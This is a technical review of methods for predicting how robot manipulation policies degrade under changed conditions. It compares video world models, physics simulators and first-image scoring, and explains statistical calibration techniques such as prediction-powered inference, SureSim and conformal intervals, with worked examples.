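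The tests under shifted conditions used five checkpoints and four kinds of change: a red, green or blue cloth on the table, an unfamiliar soft toy of about 3 to 4 inches, a larger one of 10 to 12 inches, and an unfamiliar object to handle. The edited scenes were generated first and then copied as closely as possible with real objects. In practice, the real site exists first and the edit has to match it, so generating the scenes first removes one source of error that a forecast would normally have.

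For Policy A, the checkpoint with the best nominal performance, the video model predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least, the cloth more and the new object the most. These predictions were consistent with the real trials, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. If the model misordered only one pair of the four conditions, the real success rates for that pair differed by about 12 percentage points.

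A mistake of that size could be noise in the real trials. If each of the eight checkpoints attempted the 80 nominal combinations once, about 960 trials remain for the shifted conditions, or roughly 48 for each pairing of checkpoint and kind of change. At a success rate near 50%, the 95% interval for 48 trials extends about 14 points either way. The same noise makes the correlation of 0.86 uncertain.

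The videos of Policy A also showed why the new objects hurt its performance so much. In many of the failures, the policy ignored the object in its instruction and reached for a familiar one. For example, it reached for a banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl. RoboART might have flagged the image with the brush, but an engineer couldn't have used it to learn whether the policy would drop the brush or never try to pick it up, and those problems require different training data.

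Across the five checkpoints, the predictions tracked the real success rates well within the cloth changes and within the toy changes. They separated the checkpoints less well on new objects, where every checkpoint had a low success rate. The study therefore supports using the predictions to rank changes to what is on the table. It didn't test a different table height, camera position or lighting, so it offers no evidence on several of the factors that lowered performance the most in other studies.

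### Simulated failures and simulated successes

The predictions are probably low in part because the generated video has flaws. The team lists contact with small objects as a continuing difficulty, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Such a fault can make a run fail when it would have succeeded on the real robot. Stopping after eight seconds may also count some slow successes as failures, if the real robot had more time than that.

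Other world models err in the opposite direction. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes videos in which the gripper misses an object but the object rises with it anyway. The paper attributes this to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations, in which the object nearly always moves after the gripper closes.

To fix this, they train the model on actions that no one recorded. They alter the end of a recorded movement so that the gripper arrives in the wrong place, then have the model generate several videos of the result. No real video exists for comparison, but some defects, such as an object floating in the air, can be recognised without one. A vision-language model trained on human judgements of such defects scores the videos, and reinforcement learning trains the video model to produce higher-scoring ones. On 160 altered action sequences, this extra training cut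 the share of videos with an implausible interaction from 48% to 6%.

Li and colleagues then tested whether DreamTrue could reproduce the success rates of policies. Four vision-language-action models each attempted 60 cases in RoboTwin 2.0, a physics simulator. The cases covered three two-armed tasks, each with ten starting scenes under clean textures and ten under randomised ones. DreamTrue generated a video of each attempt from its first images and all its actions. People then judged whether each video showed a success, without knowing which world model had made it. Over the 24 combinations of task, policy and texture setting, the average error in success rate was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for Ctrl-World, an earlier world model.

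In the physics simulator, 144 of the 240 attempts failed and 96 succeeded. Ctrl-World showed 26 of the failures as successes and 13 of the successes as failures. Its average bias was +5.4 points because it had 13 more false successes than false failures across the 240 attempts. DreamTrue had 12 false successes and 11 false failures, so its bias was only +0.4 points, although it still got about one attempt in ten wrong.

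The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training, because Ctrl-World and DreamTrue are different models. DreamTrue had also trained on recordings from RoboTwin 2.0, which should help it in a test there. A fairer test would have compared DreamTrue's accuracy before and after the extra training.

These counts also make it possible to work out what such mistakes do to a predicted drop. Let $p_S$ be the share of real successes that a world model shows as successes, and $p_F$ the share of real failures that it shows as successes. For a real success rate $R$, the predicted rate is

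$$\hat R=p_S R+p_F(1-R).$$

If the two shares are the same in nominal and shifted conditions, subtracting one predicted rate from the other gives

$$\hat D=(p_S-p_F)\,D .$$

The predicted drop is therefore too small whenever the model makes either kind of mistake. Subtracting a constant from the predictions does not correct this, and even a model with no average bias underestimates the drop. For a real drop of 55 points, DreamTrue's shares (89% and 8%) would give a predicted drop of 44 points, and Ctrl-World's (86% and 18%) would give 38.

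A model that never shows false successes ($p_F=0$) gets the relative drop right, but its drop in points is too small. This may describe the Veo simulator if its video quality doesn't drop in edited scenes. But an edited scene may be unfamiliar to the world model as well as to the policy. If a policy's real success rate falls from 80% to 60%, and the model correctly shows 80% of successes in familiar scenes but only 60% in edited ones, the predicted rates are 64% and 36%, a drop of 28 points instead of 20. Readers can't tell which of these cases applies from correlation and MMRV alone.

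### When failures and successes look alike

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found a much weaker connection between actions and predicted outcomes. They altered successful demonstrations by making the arm overshoot, grip too loosely, tilt its wrist or let go too early, then ran the altered actions to see which failed. One of the models they tested was Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images and outputs a value for how well the attempt should turn out. Xu and colleagues counted a value above 0.5 as a predicted success, though they don't treat the value as a calibrated probability.

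On one part of LIBERO, a version of the model with extra training on the standard data gave values above 0.5 to 80% of 484 verified failures but to only 69% of the altered sequences that still succeeded. $p_S-p_F$ is therefore negative, and a real drop of 55 points would appear as a predicted *gain* of about 6 points.

Further training on the altered sequences, with their verified outcomes, cut the share of failures mistaken for successes from 80% to between 30% and 43% in four separate training runs. In the main run, that share fell to 30%, but the share of successes mistaken for failures rose from 31% to 38%. With 62% of successes and 30% of failures counted as successes, a real drop of 55 points in the success rate would appear as a drop of about 18 points.

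On another part of LIBERO, the same model predicted failure almost every time. It gave a high value to only 2.5% of failures, but it also rejected 99% of successes. Correcting for the model's overly high predictions on the first set of tasks would therefore make its predictions on this set worse. Counting only false successes would also miss the problem, because a model that always predicts failure produces no false successes.

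Xu and colleagues used Ctrl-World to repeat the exercise for a real arm that had to pick up and place a cup. They compared each generated ending with recorded images of a success and a failure, and counted it as optimistic if it was closer to the success. After ordinary training on the scene, 27 of 30 verified failures counted as optimistic. After training that included failures, the number fell to 10.

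Human raters counted fewer false successes than the image comparison did. In the first half of that test, they judged that a version of Ctrl-World adapted to the scene showed success in 8 of 15 failed attempts, while the image comparison counted 13. For the model trained on failures, the raters counted none and the image comparison counted 6. The model trained on failures did better by both measures, but the predicted success rate depends on which one is used. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the repaired models rank policies any better.

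### Near-perfect and near-zero correlations

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive agreement with real robots. Its world model, HF-WM, was trained on robot recordings and videos of people handling objects, and then, like DreamTrue, on altered actions. The test covered six policies from RoboArena, a shared programme of real-robot evaluations, with the same 90 sessions for each policy. HF-WM generated the videos and the language model GPT-5 judged them. The predicted and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002, and they differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about two sessions in 90.

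HF-WM, however, had more information than a forecast would have. For each session it received the first image and the policy's actions, apparently the ones the real robot had carried out. Those actions reflect the policy's reactions to what happened. If the arm returns to the same spot, for example, the first grasp probably missed. DreamTrue's test on RoboTwin has the same limitation.

The small error suggests that HF-WM was reconstructing attempts more than predicting new ones. If the success rate were near 50%, two independent sets of 90 trials with the same policy would differ by about 6 points on average. Repeating the same scenes would reduce that difference somewhat, but a forecaster would still struggle to come within 2.4 points of a particular set of trials. The result is good evidence that HF-WM can show the consequences of given actions, but it doesn't show what the policy would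 do in response to HF-WM's images.

By contrast, *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 between a world model's scores and real performance across another set of six RoboArena policies. RoboArena covers a wide range of tasks and places, so the world model had to simulate many unfamiliar scenes.

The policies were also hard to tell apart. Their average progress on the tasks lay between 35% and 46%, so prediction errors of ten points could easily change their order. Even with 5,106 hardware trials over seven policies, the statistical test developed by Badithela and colleagues couldn't separate the best five. The seventh policy, which they left out of the correlation, averaged 5%. Including it would have raised the correlation for any predictor that correctly scored it far below the others. A correlation near zero is still a poor result, but it doesn't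 mean that the world model would fail to predict a drop of 55 points.

On a single towel-folding task, the correlation rose to 0.89 after a world model was fine-tuned on recordings of robots handling objects freely. Familiarity with the task and setting seems to matter a great deal, which is a problem for predicting performance in unfamiliar conditions.

Badithela and colleagues use these scores only to plan hardware tests. Their method sets a limit, usually 10%, on the chance of any mistake in the final ranking. It divides this limit among the pairs of policies, giving more to pairs that the world model's scores suggest will be easy to separate. Once it settles a comparison, it moves that pair's share to the harder pairs. Bad scores can lead to unnecessary trials, but the chance of a mistake still stays within the limit. Even good scores helped only a little, cutting the number of hardware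 trials on the towel task from 204 to 195.

None of these tests of several policies measures how well a world model predicts the drop in one policy's performance between conditions. The RoboTwin cases included a change of texture, but the reported errors combine both settings. For real robots, the most direct evidence is still the Veo study, which covered four kinds of change.

### Cost and blind spots

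The table compares the simulators with RoboART's first-image score.

| Method | Needed for a new condition | Main blind spots | Hardware evidence on drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-image score (RoboART) | Edited first images | Everything after the first moment | Twelve factors, two policies |
| Physics simulator (Colosseum V2) | A simulated scene with matching objects and cameras | Cloth, liquids, differences in appearance | Seven conditions including nominal, one policy |
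| Video model with the policy in the loop (Veo) | Edited first images, generated video and scoring | Fine contact, long tasks, properties that don't show in an image | Four kinds of change, five checkpoints |
| Video model with recorded actions (HF-WM, DreamTrue) | A completed run in that condition | The policy's reactions to the generated images | None for a controlled change |

RoboART takes far less work to set up because it needs no newly trained model. HF-WM was trained on about 45,000 robot recordings and 83,000 recordings of people, and DreamTrue on 2,232 hours of robot data. A team that can use an existing world model avoids most of this training, but may still have to adapt the model to its own robot and cameras.

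Each prediction also takes more computation, because a rollout needs repeated calls to the policy and eight seconds of generated video from four cameras, whereas RoboART passes an edited image through the policy once. Scoring is less of a burden, since watching 100 such videos takes about 13 minutes. Longer tasks are a more serious obstacle. The Gemini Robotics Team describe consistent video from several cameras over a minute or more as a future goal, so their simulator can't yet show a robot clearing a whole table.

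Both methods can miss some of the same performance drops. A video model will probably show a heavier object rising as usual, so it misses the drop in performance just as RoboART does. A physics simulator can account for the new weight if someone knows it and enters it. A raised table is also difficult for a video model, because the model has to infer from a nearly unchanged overhead image that the gripper will touch the table sooner.

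Reducing a world model's tendency to overpredict success can require many hardware runs. For the cup task, Xu and colleagues trained the model on 114 altered sequences they had run on the real arm, 90 of which failed. At 20 trials per condition, that many runs would have been enough to test the policy directly in five conditions. The extra runs would be worthwhile if the resulting model worked for many conditions or tasks, but when they moved from the cup to a cube, they couldn't establish that the improvement carried over.

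## Calibrating predictions against real trials

Engineers can use hardware trials to correct a simulator's predictions without changing the simulator, and a few dozen trials may be enough. If simulated runs succeed 60% of the time in scenes where the real robot succeeds 40% of the time, an engineer can subtract 20 points from the simulated rate for similar scenes. Statisticians understand this correction well when the robot can run some trials in the condition of interest. If nobody has tested the robot in that condition, the correction has to come from other conditions, which requires assumptions that are much harder to defend.

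### Correcting a simulator inside one condition

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a few expensive measurements with many cheap predictions. To apply their method to a raised table, an engineer runs the policy on hardware in $n$ scenes and simulates the same scenes, which gives $n$ paired trials. The engineer then simulates $N$ more scenes of the same kind. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the real attempt in scene $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $f_i$ be the same for the simulated attempt. The corrected success rate is

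$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-Y_i).$$

The first average is the uncorrected prediction, and the second is the simulator's bias in the paired trials. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}} ,$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the simulator's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of its outcomes. A constant bias does no harm because the subtraction removes it. Errors that vary from scene to scene are more of a problem, since there are only $n$ pairs to average them over.

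In other fields, using predictions can greatly reduce the number of real measurements needed. With predictions from satellite images, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 21 field-checked parcels of land to detect deforestation in the Amazon, compared with 35 without them. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human-labelled images instead of 449. When they treated the predictions as measurements, the resulting intervals missed the true value in every application.

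The method is valid even if the simulator is poor. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions merely fail to make the estimate more precise. But the paired scenes and the extra scenes must be random draws from the same population. If the engineer runs the robot only where objects are easy to reach and then simulates the whole table, the correction measures the simulator's bias only for easy positions.

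The predictions also have to be independent of the paired outcomes. Suppose an engineer adjusts the simulated friction until the simulator reproduces all 30 real results. The measured bias is then zero, but the simulator may still be wrong in new scenes. When the same few measurements have to both train the predictor and correct it, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) proposes training several versions, each without a different part of the data, and measuring each version's bias on the part it didn't use. This gave more precise estimates than setting aside one part of the data for training.

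### A worked example

The table shows invented results for 30 paired trials at a raised table.

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Real failure | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 30 |

The real success rate is 40% and the simulated rate is 60%, so the simulator overestimates success by 20 points. If 55% of 300 further simulations succeed, the corrected rate is $0.55-0.20=0.35$.

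This estimate is no more precise than the hardware trials alone. The simulator's error is +1 in seven scenes, −1 in one and 0 in the other 22, which gives a variance of 0.227. The estimate's standard error is $\sqrt{0.227/30+0.248/300}\approx 0.092$, compared with $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/30}\approx 0.089$ for the 30 real outcomes alone. The simulator's errors add slightly more noise than the extra simulations remove.

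Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the simulator a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat R_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n),\qquad \lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)} .$$

$\bar Y$ is the real success rate, $\bar f_n$ is the simulated rate in the paired scenes, and $\bar f_N$ is the simulated rate in the extra scenes. With a weight of 0 the estimate uses only the real trials, a weight of 1 gives the original method, and $\lambda^*$ gives the smallest standard error. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes that the best weight is closely related to the correlation between predictions and outcomes. In the example this correlation is 0.53 and the best weight is about 0.47. The estimate becomes $0.40+0.47\,(0.55-0.60)\approx 0.38$, and its standard error falls to about 0.077.

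With the best weight, the variance is the hardware-only variance multiplied by

$$1-\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. In the example this factor is 0.75, so 30 paired trials are worth about 40 ordinary ones. Even unlimited simulations could save only a share $\rho^2$ of the hardware trials, or 28% here. Halving the number of trials would take a correlation of 0.71. With only 30 pairs the weight is itself uncertain, and the usual intervals for this method rely on large samples, so they may be too narrow.

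The uncertainty in an estimated drop also includes the uncertainty in the baseline. If the nominal success rate is 65% from 30 trials, the estimated drop is 27 points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 50 points. Without the simulator, the interval would run from about 1 to 49 points. The simulator narrows the interval slightly, but the drop could still be anything from minor to severe.

### SureSim

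*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies prediction-powered inference to robots in a method called SureSim. SureSim calculates the average prediction from all the simulated runs, including those paired with real trials. Its confidence intervals don't rely on large samples, but every score must lie between known limits, such as 0 and 1.

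The team tested a real arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and reproduced the robot, cameras, table and background in a physics simulator. The extra simulations used objects from an existing collection of 3D models. Attempts could earn partial scores, such as 0.5 for grasping an object without placing it. The table shows their results with 60 paired evaluations per test.

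| Test | Correlation | Real average | Simulated average, same scenes | Variance of real scores | Variance of simulator's errors | Hardware evaluations saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, unfamiliar objects | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| $\pi_0$, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| $\pi_0$, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.932 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

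The researchers measured the saving by calculating how many hardware evaluations would give an equally narrow interval without simulation. A saving of 25% means that 60 paired evaluations gave an interval as narrow as about 80 ordinary ones would. For the diffusion policy, the 90% interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Each evaluation of that policy averaged five real attempts, so saving 20 evaluations saved 100 attempts.

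SureSim didn't help when $\pi_0$ started from the three easier positions. The real scores were nearly always perfect, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict, and its errors varied twice as much as the real scores. The same policy and simulator had produced a useful correlation when a fourth, harder position was included. The simulated scores apparently reflected the difficulty of this position, but not which objects would cause trouble in the easier ones.

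Judging by the averages, the simulator's bias also depended on the position. If all four positions were equally common, $\pi_0$ scored about 0.35 on hardware and 0.48 in simulation at the fourth position. The simulator was then about 13 points too high there and 5 points too low at the other three, and these errors nearly cancelled in the overall average. A correction measured at the three easy positions would have made the prediction for the fourth worse by raising it further.

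The choice of objects matters for the same reason. In the four-position test, the simulated average was 0.820 for the paired objects but 0.772 for the extra ones. SureSim therefore lowers the estimate of real performance from 0.825 to about 0.78, on the assumption that the paired objects were easier than average. This adjustment is correct if both sets represent the same population of kitchen objects. If the extra 3D models are harder to grasp than real objects, the estimate is too low, and the interval doesn't account for that error. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume a common population, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

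### Limits on the correlation

Even a perfect simulator can have a low correlation with real outcomes, because the same scene doesn't always produce the same result. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time in half of the scenes and 20% of the time in the other half. If the simulator reproduces these probabilities exactly and runs each scene once, the correlation between real and simulated outcomes is only 0.36. Averaging many simulated runs of each scene raises the correlation to 0.60, which raises the largest possible reduction in real trials from 13% to 36%. SureSim does something similar. For each real run, it averages 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions. It also uses the same random seed for the real and simulated runs.

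This correlation is between individual scenes within one condition. The correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 for RoboART and the Veo simulator compare average success rates between conditions, so they don't show how many hardware trials either method would save. A predictor could correctly rank table height as more damaging than lighting without predicting which attempts at the raised table would fail. VLAConf's scores before a run were almost no help in predicting which attempts would fail. The best weight for a predictor like that would be close to zero.

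Building the simulator may also take more time than it saves. If a hardware trial takes a minute or two, avoiding 20 trials saves less than an hour, much less than it takes to make 3D models and match cameras. The method makes more sense when trials are slow or risky, or when a team already has a simulator.

### Control variates

A control variate is an easy-to-obtain quantity that correlates with the one of interest and has a more precisely known average. The weighted formula in *PPI++* uses the simulator as a control variate. Luo and colleagues proposed a control-variate method for self-driving cars that estimates the variance from the paired data, then applies Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how likely an estimate is to fall far from its average.

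Badithela and colleagues found that control-variate intervals can be too narrow when there are few pairs of real and simulated scores. They generated artificial scores with a known average and tested how often each method's intervals contained it. With many simulated scores, the control-variate intervals contained the average less often than their stated confidence level in some settings, especially where they were narrower than SureSim's. An engineer with real data couldn't detect this, because the true average would be unknown.

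Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99% also makes the interval from Chebyshev's inequality about 3.2 times as wide, while SureSim's interval grows much more slowly. This difference matters most for safety decisions, which may require more than 90% confidence.

### Learning a correction from other conditions

If the robot can't run any trials in the new condition, the engineer can compare predicted and measured drops in conditions that someone has already tested and fit a line:

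$$D_f\approx a+b\,\hat D_f .$$

The intercept $a$ corrects a constant bias, while the slope $b$ corrects predicted drops that are too small or too large by a constant factor. In 2021, Guillory and colleagues used a similar approach for image classifiers. They measured how much a classifier's average confidence fell on a new set of images and used regression to predict the fall in accuracy.

Li and colleagues fitted lines to the DreamTrue results that give the predicted success rate as a function of the true rate, rather than the reverse. Across the 24 combinations in their test, the success rate predicted by Ctrl-World was about 0.919 times the true rate plus 8.7 points, so its predictions were most inflated where true success was low. DreamTrue's line had a slope of 1.032 and an intercept of −0.9 points, which is close to perfect agreement.

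These slopes differ from what the models' overall error counts would suggest. If Ctrl-World made the same shares of mistakes in every condition, a real drop of 55 points would appear as 38 points, but on the fitted line it appears as about 51. The shares of mistakes must therefore vary between combinations, so a correction based on overall counts could be badly wrong. Much of the variation behind the fitted lines was between tasks and policies, so a line fitted to one policy under several shifts might look different.

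A line usually fits the conditions used to draw it better than it fits new ones. To estimate its accuracy on a new factor, the engineer can leave out one factor, fit the line to the others, predict the drop for the omitted factor, and repeat for every factor. The table shows an invented example with drops in percentage points.

| Factor | Predicted drop | Measured drop | Line fitted to all six | Line fitted to the other five |
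|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person nearby | 5 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Trash can | 5 | 5 | −0.2 | −2.7 |
| Red tablecloth | 15 | 10 | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| Green light | 20 | 10 | 17.5 | 19.0 |
| Blue light | 25 | 25 | 23.4 | 23.0 |
| Table height | 50 | 55 | 52.9 | 43.8 |
| Average error | 4.2 | | 3.0 | 5.4 |

Correcting the predictions with the fitted line seems to reduce their average error from 4.2 points to 3.0. But when each factor is left out of the fit in turn and then predicted, the average error is 5.4 points, so the correction makes predictions worse. Table height affects the line most because its predicted drop is much larger than the others. The line misses the drop for table height by only 2 points when that factor is included in the fit, but by 11 points when it is left out. With six factors, it may be better to keep the original predictions or correct only their average.

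Leaving out one factor at a time can also make predictions look too accurate when several factors are alike. If the list contains red, green and blue light, the line used to predict green light is still fitted to the other two. To simulate a new kind of change, the engineer should leave out all the lighting conditions together. Testing several policies under the same factors doesn't solve this problem, because it adds no new kinds of change.

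### A surrogate model of the conditions

Liao and colleagues took a different approach, which uses no images or simulated runs. They fit a surrogate model, which predicts the policy's score directly from the settings of the factors. One of the surrogates they tested is a Gaussian process, which expects similar settings to produce similar scores. It measures the similarity of settings $x$ and $x'$ with

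$$k(x,x')=\sigma^2\exp\!\left(-\sum_i\frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the setting of factor $i$, and $\sigma^2$ reflects how much the scores vary overall. The model learns a length $\ell_i$ for each factor. A large $\ell_i$ means that changing that factor has little effect on the score.

The surrogate also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which helps choose the next hardware trial. After 30 random trials, the procedure repeatedly picks a setting that should be informative, runs it and refits the surrogate. To test this, Liao and colleagues replayed their 2,331 hardware trials of $\pi_0$ as if each were new, with a budget of 100 trials per task.

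Choosing trials in this way usually took 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the accuracy of 100 random ones. On a score that also rewards realistic uncertainty, it took 50 to 65 fewer. The best method overall used several small neural networks and chose settings where their predictions disagreed. The reduction may be somewhat smaller for other robots because the replay assumes that repeating a trial gives the same result. Liao and colleagues saw consistent behaviour from their policy, but Cowling's accidentally repeated trials often ended differently.

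The surrogate accurately predicted average scores at factor values absent from the policy's training data, but its own data included hardware trials at those values. The unfamiliar table height was also a mild test, since it lay halfway between two heights in the policy's training data, an inch from each. The surrogate can fill gaps between tested settings, but it can't predict the effect of a factor that nobody has varied. If every trial used the same lamp, the difference in lighting is always zero, and the data contain no information about the length $\ell_i$ for lighting.

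Liao and colleagues also found that the losses from changing several factors were roughly additive. Changing the camera position and table height together caused a loss of about the sum of the separate losses. If this holds elsewhere, an engineer could predict the loss from combined changes by testing each factor separately. With three camera positions and three table heights, that would mean testing five settings instead of nine.

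Additivity can't hold for large drops in success rate, because success can't fall below zero. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time in nominal conditions, 50% under a new lamp and 40% at a new table height. Adding the drops gives a predicted success rate of 10% for both changes together. If each change instead removes a fixed share of the remaining successes, the prediction is 25%. In 20 trials, the rules predict two and five successes, a difference that would be hard to detect. Liao and colleagues measured partial progress on tasks with three factors, so their result doesn't settle which rule is better for success rates.

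### Conformal intervals for a new factor

An engineer can also use earlier errors to put an interval around a new prediction, with the same conformal mathematics that sets RoboART's threshold. The engineer calculates the absolute difference between the predicted and measured success rates for each of $m$ factors, then sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For 90% confidence, the interval extends above and below the new prediction by the error at position $\lceil 0.9(m+1)\rceil$.

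With 12 factors, this is position 12, so the interval extends by the largest error seen on either side of the prediction. If the largest error was 30 points, a prediction of 40% becomes an interval from 10% to 70%, however accurate the other 11 predictions were. With eight factors or fewer, the required position doesn't exist and the interval has to cover every possible success rate. A 95% interval needs at least 19 factors.

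Noise in the hardware trials widens the interval further. Even if a predictor output the exact true success rate for 12 conditions, all near 50%, the largest gap between its predictions and the rates measured over 20 trials per condition would typically be about 20 points. The interval would then extend about 20 points either way. More trials per condition would narrow it, but the number of factors would still limit the confidence level.

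The guarantee also requires the new factor to be exchangeable with the old ones, as if all were drawn at random from the same list. Engineers rarely choose factors that way. For example, half of RoboART's twelve factors were coloured lights or coloured tables. An interval based on them might be reasonable for another table colour, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for a moved camera. The three coloured lights are also so similar that they provide less information than three unrelated changes would. If the engineer also used the same factors to fit a correction line, each factor's error should be measured against a line fitted to the other factors, and the simple guarantee no longer holds exactly.

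### Reweighting for a known shift

A new site may have the same kinds of scenes as the tests, but in different proportions. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of trials with nearby objects and 30% with distant ones. If the tests were split evenly, the average is 50%. If 80% of the objects on site will be distant, the engineer can reweight the results and predict $0.2\times70\%+0.8\times30\%=38\%$. This works if the success rate for each distance stays the same. Reweighting can't account for a new table height that makes distant objects harder to reach.

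Conformal intervals can use similar weights. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, describe a method in which each old case has a weight $w_i$, which is how common such cases are in the new setting relative to the old one. An old error counts for a share

$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j} w_j+w_{\text{new}}}$$

of the total, and the new case's own share counts as an infinite error. The interval extends to the smallest error at which the accumulated shares reach 90%. With 12 old factors of equal weight, this again gives the largest error. If the new factor has three times the weight of each old one, its share is 3/15, or 20%, and no finite interval reaches 90%.

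Mittal and Gupta tested the method on a world model that predicts features of the next camera image. They sampled from 192 recorded steps of a real robot arm, varying how often each step was drawn so that small movements were common in the calibration data and large ones in the test data. The model's errors were larger for large movements. The table shows how often intervals intended to contain the actual result 90% of the time did so as the shift increased.

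| Shift | Coverage without weights | Coverage with estimated weights | Effective number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Mild | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Moderate | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Reweighting restored the coverage, but under the strong shift a few cases had such large weights that the 500 calibration cases were equivalent to only 73. The same proportional reduction would make 12 factors equivalent to fewer than two. Limiting the largest weights made the equivalent number of cases larger, but coverage under the strong shift fell to 83.8%.

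The experiment was a favourable test because the researchers estimated the weights from the same measure of movement size that they had used to create the shift, which made the estimates almost exact. But an engineer at a new site may not know what has changed. The method also requires the old data to include every kind of case that appears in the new setting. For example, no weight can make up for a table height that never occurred in the old data.

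### After the policy is retrained

Retraining a policy can invalidate its calibration even if the robot and the simulator stay the same. Mittal and Gupta point out that a new policy chooses different actions, which can lead to situations where a world model's errors are larger. They imitated this by resampling recorded movements, but did not retrain a policy or measure success rates. Coverage fell from 90% to 55% in their experiment, which shows that the problem can be severe but doesn't establish how severe it usually is.

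Reweighting can correct for a change in actions if the world model's error for a given situation and action stays the same. But retraining is meant to change how often the policy succeeds in a given scene, so reweighting old outcomes can't give the new policy's success rate.

In their work on collecting extra demonstrations, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_0$ again on a cup-standing task, using new demonstrations at settings where it had failed. The table shows average scores out of 3 with the objects in one part of the tabletop and the tabletop at one height.

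| Camera position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Back | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| Right | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Back-right, absent from the original training | 0.28 | 1.36 |

With the new policy, which had trained on more data, the back-right camera went from the lowest score of any camera position to the highest, above both original positions. A correction based on the old policy would have predicted a drop there. Scores fell at a few other settings despite the additional data.

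Each part of the calibration needs checking after the policy is retrained. The engineer has to measure the nominal success rate again, and also recalculate RoboART's threshold because the policy's embeddings will have changed. For a simulator, the engineer can repeat some of the paired trials with the new policy and compare the bias with the old value. Some of these trials should be in shifted conditions, since the bias may have changed only there. The engineer can use the old results to choose which shifted conditions to repeat, but should include a few that used to be harmless.

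## Testing how far a predictor can be trusted

A fair test of a predictor needs conditions that had no part in building, tuning or correcting it. Trials that an engineer used to correct the predictor can't also show that it works, because its predictions will match them partly as a result of the correction. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, a fair test also needs paired real outcomes at "clearly defined evaluation units". The choice of unit determines how many data points the test provides. Tu and colleagues report a near-perfect correlation based on 540 robot sessions, but each unit is a policy, so the correlation comes from six points.

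### Fix the settings, then hold out factors and policies

Every predictor has settings. For RoboART they include the number of neighbours $k$, the size of the reference set, the layer that supplies the embedding and the wording of the edits. For a video model they include the length of the run and the rule for judging success. Before anyone runs a shifted trial, the engineer should write down these settings, the list of factors, the number of trials and the scores to report. If the settings need tuning, the engineer should tune them on some of the factors and leave those factors out of the final score. Whoever scores the trials shouldn't know the predictions.

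RoboART's published results don't meet this standard, because Majumdar and colleagues describe no tuning set separate from the twelve test factors. The effect is probably modest. Someone who picked a combination blindly should expect results close to the median of those listed. For the hybrid policy's 15 combinations, the median Spearman correlation is 0.69 and the median error is 13 points, compared with headline figures of 0.78 and 10. For the vanilla policy's 24 combinations, the medians are about 0.61 and 20 points, compared with 0.71 and 19.

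The test should hold out whole factors. If an engineer tunes the predictor on some blue-light trials and tests it on others, the test only shows whether it can predict results under blue light after tuning on blue light. Red and green light should be held out along with blue, as when fitting a correction line. Whole policies should also be held out, since someone usually wants to deploy the next version of the policy. RoboART's twelve factors fall into about five groups (lighting, table colour, added objects, a person, table height). The most demanding test would tune on one policy and four groups, then predict the fifth group for the other policy.

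Overlap between training and test data can be easy to miss. Xu and colleagues tested their repaired version of Ctrl-World on 30 pairs of successful and failed actions, but only ten of those pairs came from demonstrations they had kept out of the repair training. They rightly report those ten separately, but ten pairs is a small test.

### Three guesses to beat

A predictor should be more accurate than three simple guesses: that performance won't drop, that every factor will cause the average drop, and that the drop will be what an experienced person expects.

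Suppose that the true success rates under twelve factors run from 10% to 65% in steps of five points, and that the nominal rate is 65% (all invented). Guessing "no drop" is wrong by 27.5 points on average. Guessing the average rate of 37.5% everywhere is wrong by 15 points, or about 17 when 20 trials measure each rate. A predictor with an average error of 19 points would lose to that constant. RoboART's real success rates may be spread differently, so the example doesn't settle how it would compare, and Majumdar and colleagues don't report the comparison. (In a real test the average has to come from other factors, which makes the guess slightly worse.)

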